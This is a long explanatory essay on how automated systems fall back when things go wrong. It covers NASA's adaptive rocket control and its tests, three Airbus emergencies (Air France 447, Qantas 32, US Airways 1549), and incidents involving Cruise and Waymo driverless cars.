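The limits of 0.5 and 2.0 come from a standard safety margin. Engineers normally require a rocket to stay stable if its gain doubles or halves (a change of 6 decibels), in case their model of the rocket is wrong. AAC can use up this whole margin by itself. If k rose to 2 by mistake on a rocket that only just met the requirement, it would be on the edge of instability even if nothing else were wrong. A gain that keeps changing can also destabilise a system, even if each value would be safe if held constant. VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall (2017), in *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control*, therefore report a separate analysis of how much changing gain the rocket can tolerate.

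They also report a mathematical proof of stability, which required changes to the algorithm, but it covers only the terms that raise the gain and return it to normal. The term that responds to vibration has no such proof. Dydek and colleagues treated the lack of a proof as the great weakness of the MH-96, and by that standard the SLS design only partly fixes it. The NASA engineers kept the vibration term and examined it with approximate methods and simulations. That seems reasonable, because AAC is meant to protect against structural vibration, among other dangers, and, as Rohrs's example also showed, a proof guarantees stability only when its assumptions hold.

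Wall and colleagues simulated 2,000 launches with varying winds, masses and engine thrust. Adaptive augmenting control (AAC) did very little because the conventional controller could handle the variation. AAC is designed to do little in such conditions, so ordinary simulations hardly tested how it would behave in an emergency. To test that, the engineers had to invent failures severe enough to defeat the conventional controller.

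In one of Orr and VanZwieten's simulations, the aerodynamic force tending to turn the rocket off course was three times what the designers had planned for, and a strong wind shear also struck. The rocket exceeded its load limit without AAC but survived when AAC raised k to about 1.5. In another, the first bending vibration had a frequency 30% lower than expected and appeared twice as strong as expected at the sensor. The conventional controller shook the rocket to its structural limit, while AAC cut k almost to 0.5 and kept the rocket stable. In later simulations of the SLS, AAC added an average of 5 decibels of margin, so the gain could be wrong by a further factor of about 1.8 before the rocket lost stability.

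### Tests on an F/A-18

In November and December 2013, NASA ran the SLS control software on an F/A-18 fighter. Another program used the same inversion method as the Delft controller to make the jet respond in pitch like the much heavier rocket. On each test trajectory, the jet climbed steeply and then lowered its nose at 0.75 degrees per second for about 70 seconds, as the rocket does during its ascent. NASA's counts of these trajectories range from 95 to more than 100.

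The crews flew each failure with AAC on and off. In one case, the simulated rocket was aerodynamically unstable, met a wind shear and had two engine failures. It was lost with AAC off but recovered with AAC on. The results for vibration were more mixed. *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (Hanson, Miller and colleagues, 2015) describes a case with an unstable structural vibration in which AAC saved the rocket in the simulator but only delayed its loss in flight. The jet's ailerons, which produced the vibration, were more effective than predicted.

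The flights also revealed a flaw. Miller, Orr and colleagues (2015) report in *Airborne Simulation of Launch Vehicle Dynamics* that in tests with sloshing fuel, small timing differences between the jet and the simulator were enough to make the gain oscillate. The gain also oscillated when the engineers deliberately made the controller excite a real vibration in the jet's fuselage. AAC reduced the vibration, but the signal that lowered the gain arrived late, so the gain went too far down and then too far up, and the vibration came back. This is the instability of overly fast adaptation described above. After more analysis and simulator tests, the engineers made a small change to the SLS design. They also found several software bugs by following up anomalies that looked insignificant.

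Two pilots flew 25 trajectories with a prototype manual mode, and the tests exposed a problem that NASA had already met on the X-15. When one pilot steered briskly, AAC treated the movements as vibration and lowered the gain. The rocket responded more weakly, so the pilot steered harder and the gain fell further. On one flight with nothing wrong, the gain was at or near its lower limit for much of the time. The other pilot moved the stick more gently and did not have this problem. The pilot and the neural network had also adapted against each other on NASA's F-15.

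AAC slightly increased the tendency to oscillate in the normal and sluggish cases, and greatly reduced it when the initial gain was too high. The prototype was hard to fly with or without AAC, and about 80% of ratings indicated compromised performance or worse, so these results are weak evidence of how a finished manual mode would perform. Hanson and colleagues recommend filtering the pilot's inputs if NASA combines AAC with manual steering. Pilots can also learn to steer more gently, but Hanson and colleagues doubt they could do so in an emergency.

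### Artemis I

The SLS first flew on 16 November 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission, and AAC ran until the main engines shut down. VanZwieten and colleagues report that k generally stayed within 10% of 1, except in yaw for a 20-second period when the two solid boosters were burning out and their thrust was uneven. The engineers had expected AAC to respond then, and k remained well inside the range they had predicted.

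In roll, k moved more than the standard simulations had predicted after the boosters separated. The engineers later traced this mainly to friction in the bearings on which the engines swivel. When they added the friction to their models, the simulations also showed more roll activity. Engineers can therefore use the record of how k changed to find a modelling error that had little effect on the flight. The MH-96 had compensated for faults that went unnoticed until technicians found them afterwards, and an adaptive controller is safer when someone examines what it has been compensating for.

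Artemis I is good evidence that AAC does not interfere with a healthy rocket. The flight did not test whether AAC can save a failing one, so the evidence for that still comes from the simulations and the F/A-18 flights.

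## Air France 447, Qantas 32 and US Airways 1549, where the crew had to take over

NASA's adaptive controllers kept flying the aircraft when conditions changed. An airliner's autopilot usually disconnects instead, and the pilots have to fly while they work out what has happened. Three Airbus crews faced sudden failures in 2009 and 2010. Ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France 447, geese wrecked both engines of US Airways 1549, and an engine on Qantas 32 burst and cut about 650 wires. All 228 people on the Air France flight died, and everyone on the other two survived.

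### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. About eight minutes after the captain left for a rest, with two copilots in charge, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation authority BEA, gives the sequence of events almost to the second.

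When the measured airspeeds stopped agreeing, the autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected, and the flight-control computers changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". In normal law, the computers stop a pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings stall. The version of alternate law that flight 447 entered lacks this protection, so the pilots lost it just as they began to fly by hand.

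| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The copilot in the right seat takes control and raises the nose |
| 0:03 | The left speed display goes wrong |
| 0:11 | The other copilot remarks that they have lost the speeds |
| 0:31 | The left display is correct again, at 223 knots |
| 0:46 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| About 1:00 | All the speed displays agree again, at 185 knots |
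| 1:37 | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The left display was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54 and the right display for at most 61. The copilot in the left seat, trying to help, prolonged the right display's error by switching it to another data source just as the original one was about to become valid. The readings failed again later because of the stall.

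The original fault lasted about a minute, and within that minute the pilot flew the aircraft out of its safe envelope. The aircraft had been cruising with its nose about 2.5 degrees up. The pilot raised the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute to about 38,000 feet.

A climb that steep uses up speed. If thrust only balances drag, an aircraft that starts at speed v₁ and climbs a height h ends at a speed v₂, where

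v₂² = v₁² − 2gh

Flight 447's initial airspeed was roughly 240 metres per second. After a climb of 3,000 feet (914 metres), the formula gives 199 metres per second. The air is also about 13% thinner at the top, and lift depends on air density times the square of the speed, so the wings produce about 40% less lift at the same angle to the airflow. To hold its height, the aircraft would need a much steeper angle, but at that altitude an increase of only a few degrees causes a stall. The actual loss of speed was larger because the engines were producing less thrust than level flight needed.

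### The fallback for unreliable airspeed

Airbus had prepared a fallback for this fault. An aircraft of known weight at a known height settles at a predictable speed for each combination of pitch (nose angle) and thrust, so pilots who set both can fly safely without a speed reading. The procedure tells them to turn off the automatic systems, set pitch and thrust from memory, and then look up more exact values in a table. They work out which sensor is faulty only after that. For level flight, the table would presumably have given a pitch close to the one the aircraft already had in cruise, with the engine fans at about 95% of their rated speed instead of 84%.

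Neither copilot called for the procedure, although both had remarked on the speeds. The BEA attributes much of this to the aircraft's alarms and displays. A loud alarm sounded when the autopilot disconnected, but the speed fault was easy to miss. The computers had detected the sudden drop in measured speed and reacted to it, but the messages on the screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the automatic throttle. One message gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which could suggest that flying too fast was the main danger.

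The wording of the procedure was another obstacle. Air France reserved the memorised actions for faults that dangerously affected the flight, which pilots tended to interpret as a risk of hitting the ground. Their training encouraged that interpretation because they practised the manoeuvre at low altitude. Both copilots had done an unreliable-airspeed exercise in a simulator within the previous six months, but in it the speeds disagreed without any of the failure messages that appeared in large numbers on flight 447.

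The BEA compared seventeen similar events and found that those crews, too, had rarely used the procedure. Some faced so many warnings that they could not tell which procedure to choose. Others were certain that their speeds were wrong, and thought a procedure for "doubtful" airspeed was meant for less obvious cases. In the incidents known before the accident, the aircraft had stayed close to their flight paths, so the airline, Airbus and the authorities assumed that having a procedure kept the risk under control. The good outcomes hid the fact that crews were not using it. Air France had meanwhile begun to fit better probes, and the first modified aircraft was ready two days before the accident.

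For the first few seconds, the pilots of flight 447 hardly needed a new policy. In alternate law, the A330 more or less holds level flight if the pilot makes no pitch inputs and only small corrections in roll. Flying this way would have given the crew time to find the right procedure, but it would not have worked indefinitely, because with too little thrust the aircraft would have slowed until it stalled.

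### Surprise and the stall warning

The BEA considers the surprise normal for any crew and the first pull on the stick fairly easy to understand, but it has more trouble explaining why the pilot kept the nose up. The aircraft was rolling, and the pilot, who had no practice flying by hand at that height, was moving the stick almost from stop to stop to control it. Before the fault, the pilot had also wanted to climb out of the cloud. Either may have contributed, but the recorders can't show what the pilot was trying to do.

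The other copilot noticed the climb and asked the pilot several times to descend, but didn't name a pitch or height to aim for. He then went back to the failure messages. Each A330 pilot has a separate sidestick and cannot easily see what the other is doing with theirs, especially at night. An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning.

The flight director, whose bars had misled the crew of American 191, made matters worse. Its bars disappeared along with the airspeed readings. Unlike the autopilot, which stays off until a pilot re-engages it, the flight director later came back automatically, in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The BEA thinks the pilot probably tried to follow it.

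The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. Nothing on the speed display confirmed it, and the A330 does not show pilots the angle at which the wings meet the air. Two brief warnings just after the autopilot disconnected may have made this one less believable. The aircraft was also shaking. On an A330 such shaking occurs only near a stall, but the copilots' training had linked it to excessive speed as well. At one point the pilot said he had an impression of speed and closed the throttles.

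The stall warning then became misleading. The computers reject angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed is below 60 knots, so the warning stopped when the stall was at its deepest. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, the pilot seems to have responded by pulling back, which silenced it. A pilot who took the silence as a sign of improvement would have learned to pull back, which was the wrong response.

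The copilots also tried to escalate to the captain. The one in the left seat began calling him a second before the continuous warning started, and he reached the cockpit 52 seconds after the first call. The copilots told him they had lost control and had tried everything, but they didn't mention the climb. The altimeter showed about 35,000 feet, close to the altitude when he had left. By then the aircraft was meeting the air at an angle of more than 40 degrees. The BEA doubts that any crew could have recovered it without great determination and a clear understanding of the problem, so the captain probably arrived about a minute too late to help.

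### Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010, Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 with 469 people aboard, had just left Singapore for Sydney when a turbine disc burst in its inner left engine. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) traces the burst to a badly machined oil pipe that cracked and started a fire. Fragments tore through the left wing and cut wiring there and in the belly, where some of the wires were backups for those in the wing. The aircraft lost one hydraulic system, the lift devices on the front of the wings, part of its braking and its ability to dump fuel.

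The captain of Qantas 32 heard two bangs at 7,000 feet and immediately set the autopilot to hold altitude and heading. The automatic throttle had failed, so he reduced thrust by hand. The flight path was therefore stable before anyone began diagnosing the problem, whereas the crew of Air France 447 never stabilized theirs.

The monitoring system then displayed a stream of failures, each with a procedure to follow. The crew considered returning at once, climbing or holding. The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so they chose to hold, circling within about 30 nautical miles of the airport, and told the controllers they would need half an hour. The procedures took about 50 minutes. As they worked, the crew repeatedly reviewed the decision to hold, checking how much fuel was left.

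The Qantas 32 crew had unusual help from two check captains and a relief pilot, who were also in the cockpit. The relief pilot went to look at the wing, as Dennis Fitch had done on United 232, and confirmed that fuel was pouring out. The crew then declined to move any more fuel between tanks, since they did not know which parts of the fuel system were intact. This was a sensible departure from procedure, because a fuel transfer that is safe through intact pipes may do harm when the pipes are leaking.

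After finishing the procedures, the crew turned from the list of failures to what still worked and whether that was enough to land safely. Their landing calculation program had difficulty processing so many faults, but it eventually showed that the runway was long enough. The aircraft weighed 432 tonnes, 41 tonnes above its normal maximum landing weight.

Before leaving the holding area, the captain disconnected the autopilot and flew by hand to check how well he could control the aircraft. The crew repeated this controllability check each time they changed the configuration for landing. If an aircraft handles badly during a check, the pilot can speed up or undo the last change while the aircraft is still high enough to recover. The crews of American 191 and El Al 1862 discovered the limits of their damaged aircraft only when they crossed them close to the ground. But a check covers only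 the speeds and settings the crew tries. On the approach to Singapore, the autopilot disconnected twice because of limits on the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, and the captain flew the last 800 feet by hand.

Qantas 32 landed about an hour and three quarters after the engine burst and stopped 150 metres from the end of the runway. Nobody aboard was hurt. If the crew had returned immediately, they would have landed an even heavier aircraft without knowing that its brakes and wings were impaired, and it might well have run off the end.

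Holding was also more dangerous than the crew could have known. The ATSB found that a fragment had started a flash fire inside a wing tank, which went out because conditions in the tank could not sustain it. If it had kept burning, spending 50 minutes on procedures could have been fatal. The crew were right to wait given what they knew, but they were also lucky that the fire went out.

### US Airways 1549

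On 15 January 2009, flight 1549, an Airbus A320 with 155 people aboard, hit a flock of Canada geese at about 3,000 feet after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport. Both engines lost nearly all their thrust. The plane landed on the Hudson River three and a half minutes later, according to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*.

The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, took control about 12 seconds after the strike and soon called for the checklist for losing both engines. NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) accepts that this was the best checklist available, but it didn't fit the altitude. Airbus had designed it for failures above 20,000 feet, where its aircraft spend most of their time, and had not considered writing one for low altitude. The three-page list called for 300 knots to restart the engines, but the plane was too low to reach that speed. The first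 officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that were too damaged to restart. The crew completed about a third of the list and never reached the instructions for landing on water.

Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, almost at once, although it comes late in the checklist. This kept the electrical supply going and the flight controls in normal law, the mode that includes the stall protection Air France 447 would lose four and a half months later. The protection mattered because in the last 200 feet the aircraft was 15 to 19 knots slower than the lowest speed normally considered safe. But the protection also limited how far Sullenberger could raise the nose to soften the landing.

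### What 35 seconds cost

Investigators later had pilots try to glide back to an airport in a simulator. The pilots flew 20 runs, and the investigators discarded five because of bad data or malfunctions. In the other 15, the pilots turned towards an airport immediately after losing thrust.

| Destination | Attempts | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
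| Teterboro, runway 19 | 2 | 1 |
| All immediate turns | 15 | 8 |
| LaGuardia, runway 13, after 35 seconds | 1 | 0 |

The 35-second delay allowed time to recognise how much thrust was gone and choose what to do. The NTSB concluded that ditching gave the best chance of survival. The delayed run is weak evidence by itself, though, because two of the seven immediate attempts at the same runway also failed. A single failure would not be surprising even if the delay had made no difference.

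The geometry of the flight provides stronger evidence. In *Emergency Landing Automation Aids*, Atkins (2010) fed the recorded positions of US Airways 1549 into a program that looks for a gliding path to a runway. The times below are measured from the flight's highest point, which it reached seconds after the bird strike.

| Delay (seconds) | Height (feet) | Best runway within reach |
|---|---|---|
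| 4 | 3,026 | 31, into the wind |
| 8 | 2,949 | 13, with the wind behind |
| 12 | 2,789 | 22, with little margin |
| 16 | Lower still | None |

Between the first and third rows, the aircraft lost 237 feet. At the program's glide rate of 2.5 nautical miles per 1,000 feet, that is 0.6 of a mile of range, and the aircraft also flew nearly 0.4 of a mile further from LaGuardia. Eight seconds of delay therefore reduced its reach by about one mile. Seventeen seconds after the strike, Sullenberger said aloud that both engines had failed, and five seconds later he sent a distress call. By the time the crew had identified the problem, the last reachable runway was moving out of range or already out of range.

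Sullenberger later testified that turning back would have been "an irrevocable choice", because a glide that fell short would have left nowhere else to land. The route back would also have crossed Manhattan. MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) reports that Airbus considered a return technically feasible but agreed with the pilots' decision. The simulator pilots succeeded only 53% of the time, even with an immediate turn. If falling short would have killed everyone, turning back was the better choice only if the chance of surviving a river landing was less than about even.

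The river was not safe either. In 12 simulated ditchings, pilots tried to touch down at the shallow half-degree angle used to certify the aircraft. Eleven came down at 1.5 to 3.6 degrees, and the real aircraft came down at 3.4. The impact damaged the fuselage and seriously injured five people, but everyone got out.

A computer could have done some of the deliberation beforehand. The program that Atkins used finds a path in under a second, so it could show pilots a reachable runway as soon as the thrust fails. The idea is promising, but the program had no model of buildings or terrain, and the result depends on a pilot accepting its advice within seconds. The NTSB wanted engines that report their own damage, which would have spared the first officer the attempts to restart them. Three US projects had worked on this since 1998, but all ended early, mainly for lack of money.

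### Time, information and a simple fallback

| | Time available | Information at the start | Simple fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | 46 seconds to the continuous stall warning, 4 min 23 s to impact | Many symptoms, and no message naming the cause | Set pitch and thrust (not used) |
| US Airways 1549 | Seconds to reach a runway, 3.5 minutes to the water | Both engines had lost thrust, but not that the damage was permanent | Glide to the river (used) |
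| Qantas 32 | About 1 h 45 min | A long list of failures with no overall picture | Hold height and heading near the airport (used) |

The US Airways crew had much better information than the Air France crew. They heard and felt the engines fail, and they knew that an aircraft without thrust has to glide. The Air France crew had to infer a sensor fault from its side effects, at night, while flying an aircraft that handled in an unfamiliar way. They had nearly a minute longer before impact than the US Airways crew, so lack of time cannot be the whole explanation for the crash.

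The fallbacks also differed in how much diagnosis they required. Gliding and holding height both make sense before anyone knows exactly what has broken. The unreliable-airspeed procedure was at least as simple to fly, but the crew had to recognise the fault before they would call for it. Crews are most likely to leave such a fallback unused after a poor handover, when they need it most. It would be safer to make a steady pitch and thrust the automatic response to any unexplained autopilot disconnection in cruise, and diagnose the fault afterwards. This would do almost no harm if the airspeed readings were correct.

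Three famous flights are a small, selected sample, and the crews' circumstances differed in other ways. For example, the US Airways captain was in the cockpit throughout, and both that flight and Qantas 32 flew in daylight and good visibility. Still, the Air France handover could have been better without any new sensor, because the computers had already rejected the speed readings, and a message naming that fault would have pointed the crew to the right procedure.

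### Training for surprise

The BEA made 41 recommendations after Air France 447, several on pilot training and simulators. It had found that the copilots had never practised the unreliable-airspeed procedure, or flying by hand, at high altitude. They had experienced stalls only in a few exercises at lower altitudes, and in those they knew the warning was coming. After US Airways 1549, the NTSB asked regulators to require a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude.

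In 2013 the FAA ordered US airlines to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and other upsets, in which an aircraft departs sharply from its intended attitude or speed. It gave them until March 2019 to comply. European regulators phased in similar training over the same decade. These rules address one gap in the copilots' experience, since a pilot who has felt a full stall in a simulator should recognise one more easily.

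It is harder to tell whether such training prepares pilots for surprise. Accidents like Air France 447 are so rare that a few years without one prove little. Doing well in a rehearsed exercise doesn't prove much either, since the Air France copilots had already had a session on unreliable airspeed. The US Airways flight is somewhat more encouraging, because its first officer had just finished training and found the right checklist immediately, and Sullenberger told investigators that the company's training had helped. But the first officer only had to remember where to find a procedure, which is easier than recognising a fault that looks different from the one in the exercise. A convincing test would give trained and untrained crews an unannounced failure with unfamiliar symptoms, though it would surprise each pilot only once.

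## Driverless cars that stop, pull over or call for help

When an airliner's autopilot disconnects, the pilots take over, as they had to on Air France 447. A driverless taxi has nobody aboard who can, but unlike an aircraft it can stop, so its usual fallback is to stop somewhere and ask a person in a distant office what to do. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless Cruise car pulled over with a woman trapped underneath it. Two years later, a power cut left Waymo cars waiting in the road for answers. On freeways in 2026, other Waymo cars drove into closed lanes when they should have stopped or turned away.

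### The minimal risk condition

A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a driverless car should reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. The term comes from a standard of SAE International, an engineers' association. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that, despite its name, the state only has to reduce the risk of a crash and need not be the safest option available.

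Cruise had several ways of reaching such a state. Its software ranked faults by how much driving ability the car had left.

| Degraded state | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Finishes its shift |
| 2 | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
| 3 | Pulls over to a safe place at the side of the road |
| 4 | Slows gradually to a stop while steering clear of junctions and other high-risk areas |
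| 5 | Stops quickly in its lane |

The responses sensibly get simpler as the car loses ability. But pulling over is still driving, so the software has to detect what is around the car, which it may do incorrectly after a collision.

Remote staff usually advise the car and leave the driving to its software. Waymo's "fleet response" agents, for example, answer questions the software sends about a particular situation, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Cruise's remote staff were contractors in Arizona, several hundred miles from San Francisco. Nobody watched each car continuously, so a person who connected after an incident first had to work out what had happened.

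### The Cruise collision

Cruise (2024) published two reports on the collision, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman crossing against the signal at Fifth and Market Streets stopped in the lane to the left of an empty Cruise car. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The table combines Exponent's timings with one from Koopman, who puts the remote connection within five seconds of the impact.

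| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | The pedestrian lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | Traction control registers a slipping wheel |
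| Within 5 | Remote staff connect |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

After a collision, the software chose a response based on what the car had hit, which side of the car had hit it and how severe the impact seemed. If the front of the car hit a person, the car would make an emergency stop and stay where it was. After a side collision, which the software ranked as less severe, the car would pull over.

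The car detected the impact but got its location wrong. To locate an impact, the software looked up where nearby objects had been just beforehand. The woman was lying so low and so close to the car that its lidars (laser sensors) could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact.

The car had failed to keep identifying her as a pedestrian, but that made no difference at this point because, after a collision, its software treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person.

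A second error then set the car moving. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pullover was supposed to end, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software looked for somewhere else to stop. Exponent calls the side classification the root cause and the map a contributing factor. From its account, it seems that correcting either error would have kept the car still.

The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but never tracked them. The car stopped because her body resisted its motion, a wheel slipped, and the left rear wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the others. This mismatch, a residual in the sense used earlier, was a much cruder signal than the camera's images and couldn't identify the cause, but it was enough to stop the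 car. Without it, the pullover might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Exponent describes this last stop as immediate. It took three seconds, and Koopman notes that the degraded state in question calls for gradual slowing.

### Whether the car should have waited

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) states that with updated software the car would have remained stationary. The first impact would still have happened, but the car would not have dragged the woman. The California DMV (2023), which issues permits for driverless cars, wrote in its suspension order that the pullover increased the risk of further injury and may have caused further injury. Koopman has no doubt that it made her injuries much worse. A contractor at the scene found blood and pieces of skin two to three car lengths from where the car finally stopped, which supports Koopman's stronger view.

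Staying put after a harmless bump blocks a lane for a few minutes, whereas moving off with a person underneath can maim or kill them. Because the second mistake is so much worse, the switching threshold described earlier is very low, and the car should have stayed still even if the chance that someone was trapped was small.

Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote staff after any detected collision. The wait would have been short in this case because, according to notes from Cruise's interviews, one remote operator saw the pedestrian thrown onto the car's hood and heard the bumps, while another saw the car already pulling over. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed the car to clear the road quickly because its stranded cars had drawn so much criticism, which seems plausible.

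Calling a person for help doesn't guarantee a good decision. Cruise's remote staff reportedly labelled the crash a "minor collision". A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman finds no sign that anyone at Cruise did.

Koopman and Exponent also disagree about whether the car could have avoided the first impact. Koopman concludes that it could have. Exponent says it might not have been able to, even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting the woman. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that the car could have avoided the impact by requesting the brakes 0.78 seconds beforehand, when she landed in its lane. The Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that. It is reasonable to expect a car to slow down after a crash in the next lane, even if reacting the instant she landed is a lot to ask of a computer.

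Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. Cruise staff briefed regulators that day without mentioning it. They played, or tried to play, the full video over a poor connection and waited for questions. The DMV says it saw only the part up to the first stop and heard about the rest from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars, and had stopped operating by the time NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, closed its investigation (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

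### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars' software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes the software also sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

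This time so many cars asked for help at once that a backlog built up, and some waited in streets that were already jammed. Waymo says its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, presumably counting each crossing separately, so the driving rule mostly worked. Its account doesn't include how many cars were stuck or for how long.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction is useful, but the two are connected because the software determined how often the cars requested help. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, also points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the remote system handles each car separately.

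Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It then began updating the whole fleet with information about regional power cuts, so that cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and coordinate further with the city.

### Why the queue grows so fast

In an invented example, a company has 1,000 cars in a city. Each car asks for help about once every 100 minutes, so the office gets an average of 10 requests a minute. A remote agent takes one minute to answer each request. If the cars ask independently, the number of requests per minute has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2. A staff of 20 covers the average plus three standard deviations, and fewer than one request in 200 has to wait.

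Then the power fails where 300 of the cars are driving, and each of those now asks once every 10 minutes.

| | Requests per minute |
|---|---|
| 300 cars among dark signals | 30 |
| 700 cars elsewhere | 7 |
| Total | 37 |
| Most that 20 agents can answer | 20 |

At first the queue grows by 17 cars a minute. It levels off only because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't ask anything new. If T is the time in minutes from a request to its answer, the queue is steady when

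30 / (1 + T/10) + 7 / (1 + T/100) = 20

which gives a T of about 12 minutes. Some 236 cars are then standing still at any moment, including more than half of those among the dark signals. Another 74 or so of the stopped cars are in parts of the city that still have power, because their ordinary questions are in the same queue. The real situation would be worse, since each stopped car also gets in the way of others.

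A company becomes more vulnerable to this as its fleet grows, because it needs far fewer agents per car to handle ordinary demand. With 10,000 cars, ordinary demand averages 100 requests a minute with a standard deviation of 10, so 130 agents provide the same margin of three standard deviations. A power cut on the same scale produces 370 requests a minute, which is 2.8 times what those agents can answer, compared with 1.85 times for the smaller fleet.

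The smaller company could hire 20 more agents, but on an ordinary day three quarters of the 40 would have nothing to do. It would be cheaper to have the cars request help less often. If cars near dark signals did so once every 50 minutes, total demand would be 13 requests a minute, well within the capacity of the original 20 agents. Waymo's update works in roughly this way. But the software then makes more of the crossings without a check, and any flaw in its rule for dark signals affects every car at the same time.

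A person could also answer all the cars at once, by confirming that the power is out in a district and that every car there should treat dark signals as four-way stops. The office first has to notice that the requests have a common cause. The surge in requests is excellent evidence of this, much stronger than what a single car gets from one dark signal. A detector that watches for a jump from 10 requests a minute to 37 collects about 21 units of evidence a minute. By the delay formula in the first section, it would report the change in about 40 seconds, even if it were set to raise only one false alarm a year.

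Insurance Journal quotes Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, as saying the episode shows a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. Regulators could reasonably start by requiring companies to test it against a citywide failure, because its performance in a quiet month is almost no evidence of how it would perform during such a failure.

### Closed freeway lanes

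Waymo's cars stopped too readily in the power cut. On freeways they did the opposite, and kept driving after the road had changed.

Neowin reports, from Waymo's recall filing, that one car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. American Bazaar (2026) reports that, according to the federal regulator, the software may have either missed the closure signs or given priority to avoiding some other hazard.

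In June Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because their software might let them enter a closed construction zone and keep driving (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix. On 16 June it began installing an update to help cars avoid these zones and recognise when they were inside one (*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, 2026).

The update did not end the closed-lane incidents. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. In one case, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates this case to 5 November.

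At around the same time, highway patrol cars were running a rolling roadblock, driving slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic and keep the road ahead clear. A Waymo car tried to get past them and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. Overtaking slow vehicles is normally a sound policy on a freeway, but the software apparently failed to recognise that the police were driving slowly on purpose.

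California's DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, calling its freeway operations an "imminent hazard" because of the workers and equipment in the construction zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide, for the second time that year. This affected the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

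By the end of November, Waymo had issued two further recalls, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. One dealt with cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand, a fault Waymo had fixed before filing the notice. The other dealt with the closed lanes, and Waymo's only remedy so far was to keep the cars off freeways. For Waymo, that is a crude but safe fallback that requires no software to recognise a closure, and its main drawback is slower trips.

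Remote staff are little help with this kind of failure. A car contacts them only if its software detects something unusual, so a missed closure sign doesn't trigger a request for advice. Even when the software detects a change, its response can be inadequate. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because, according to NHTSA, the software might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes an empty car that encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April.

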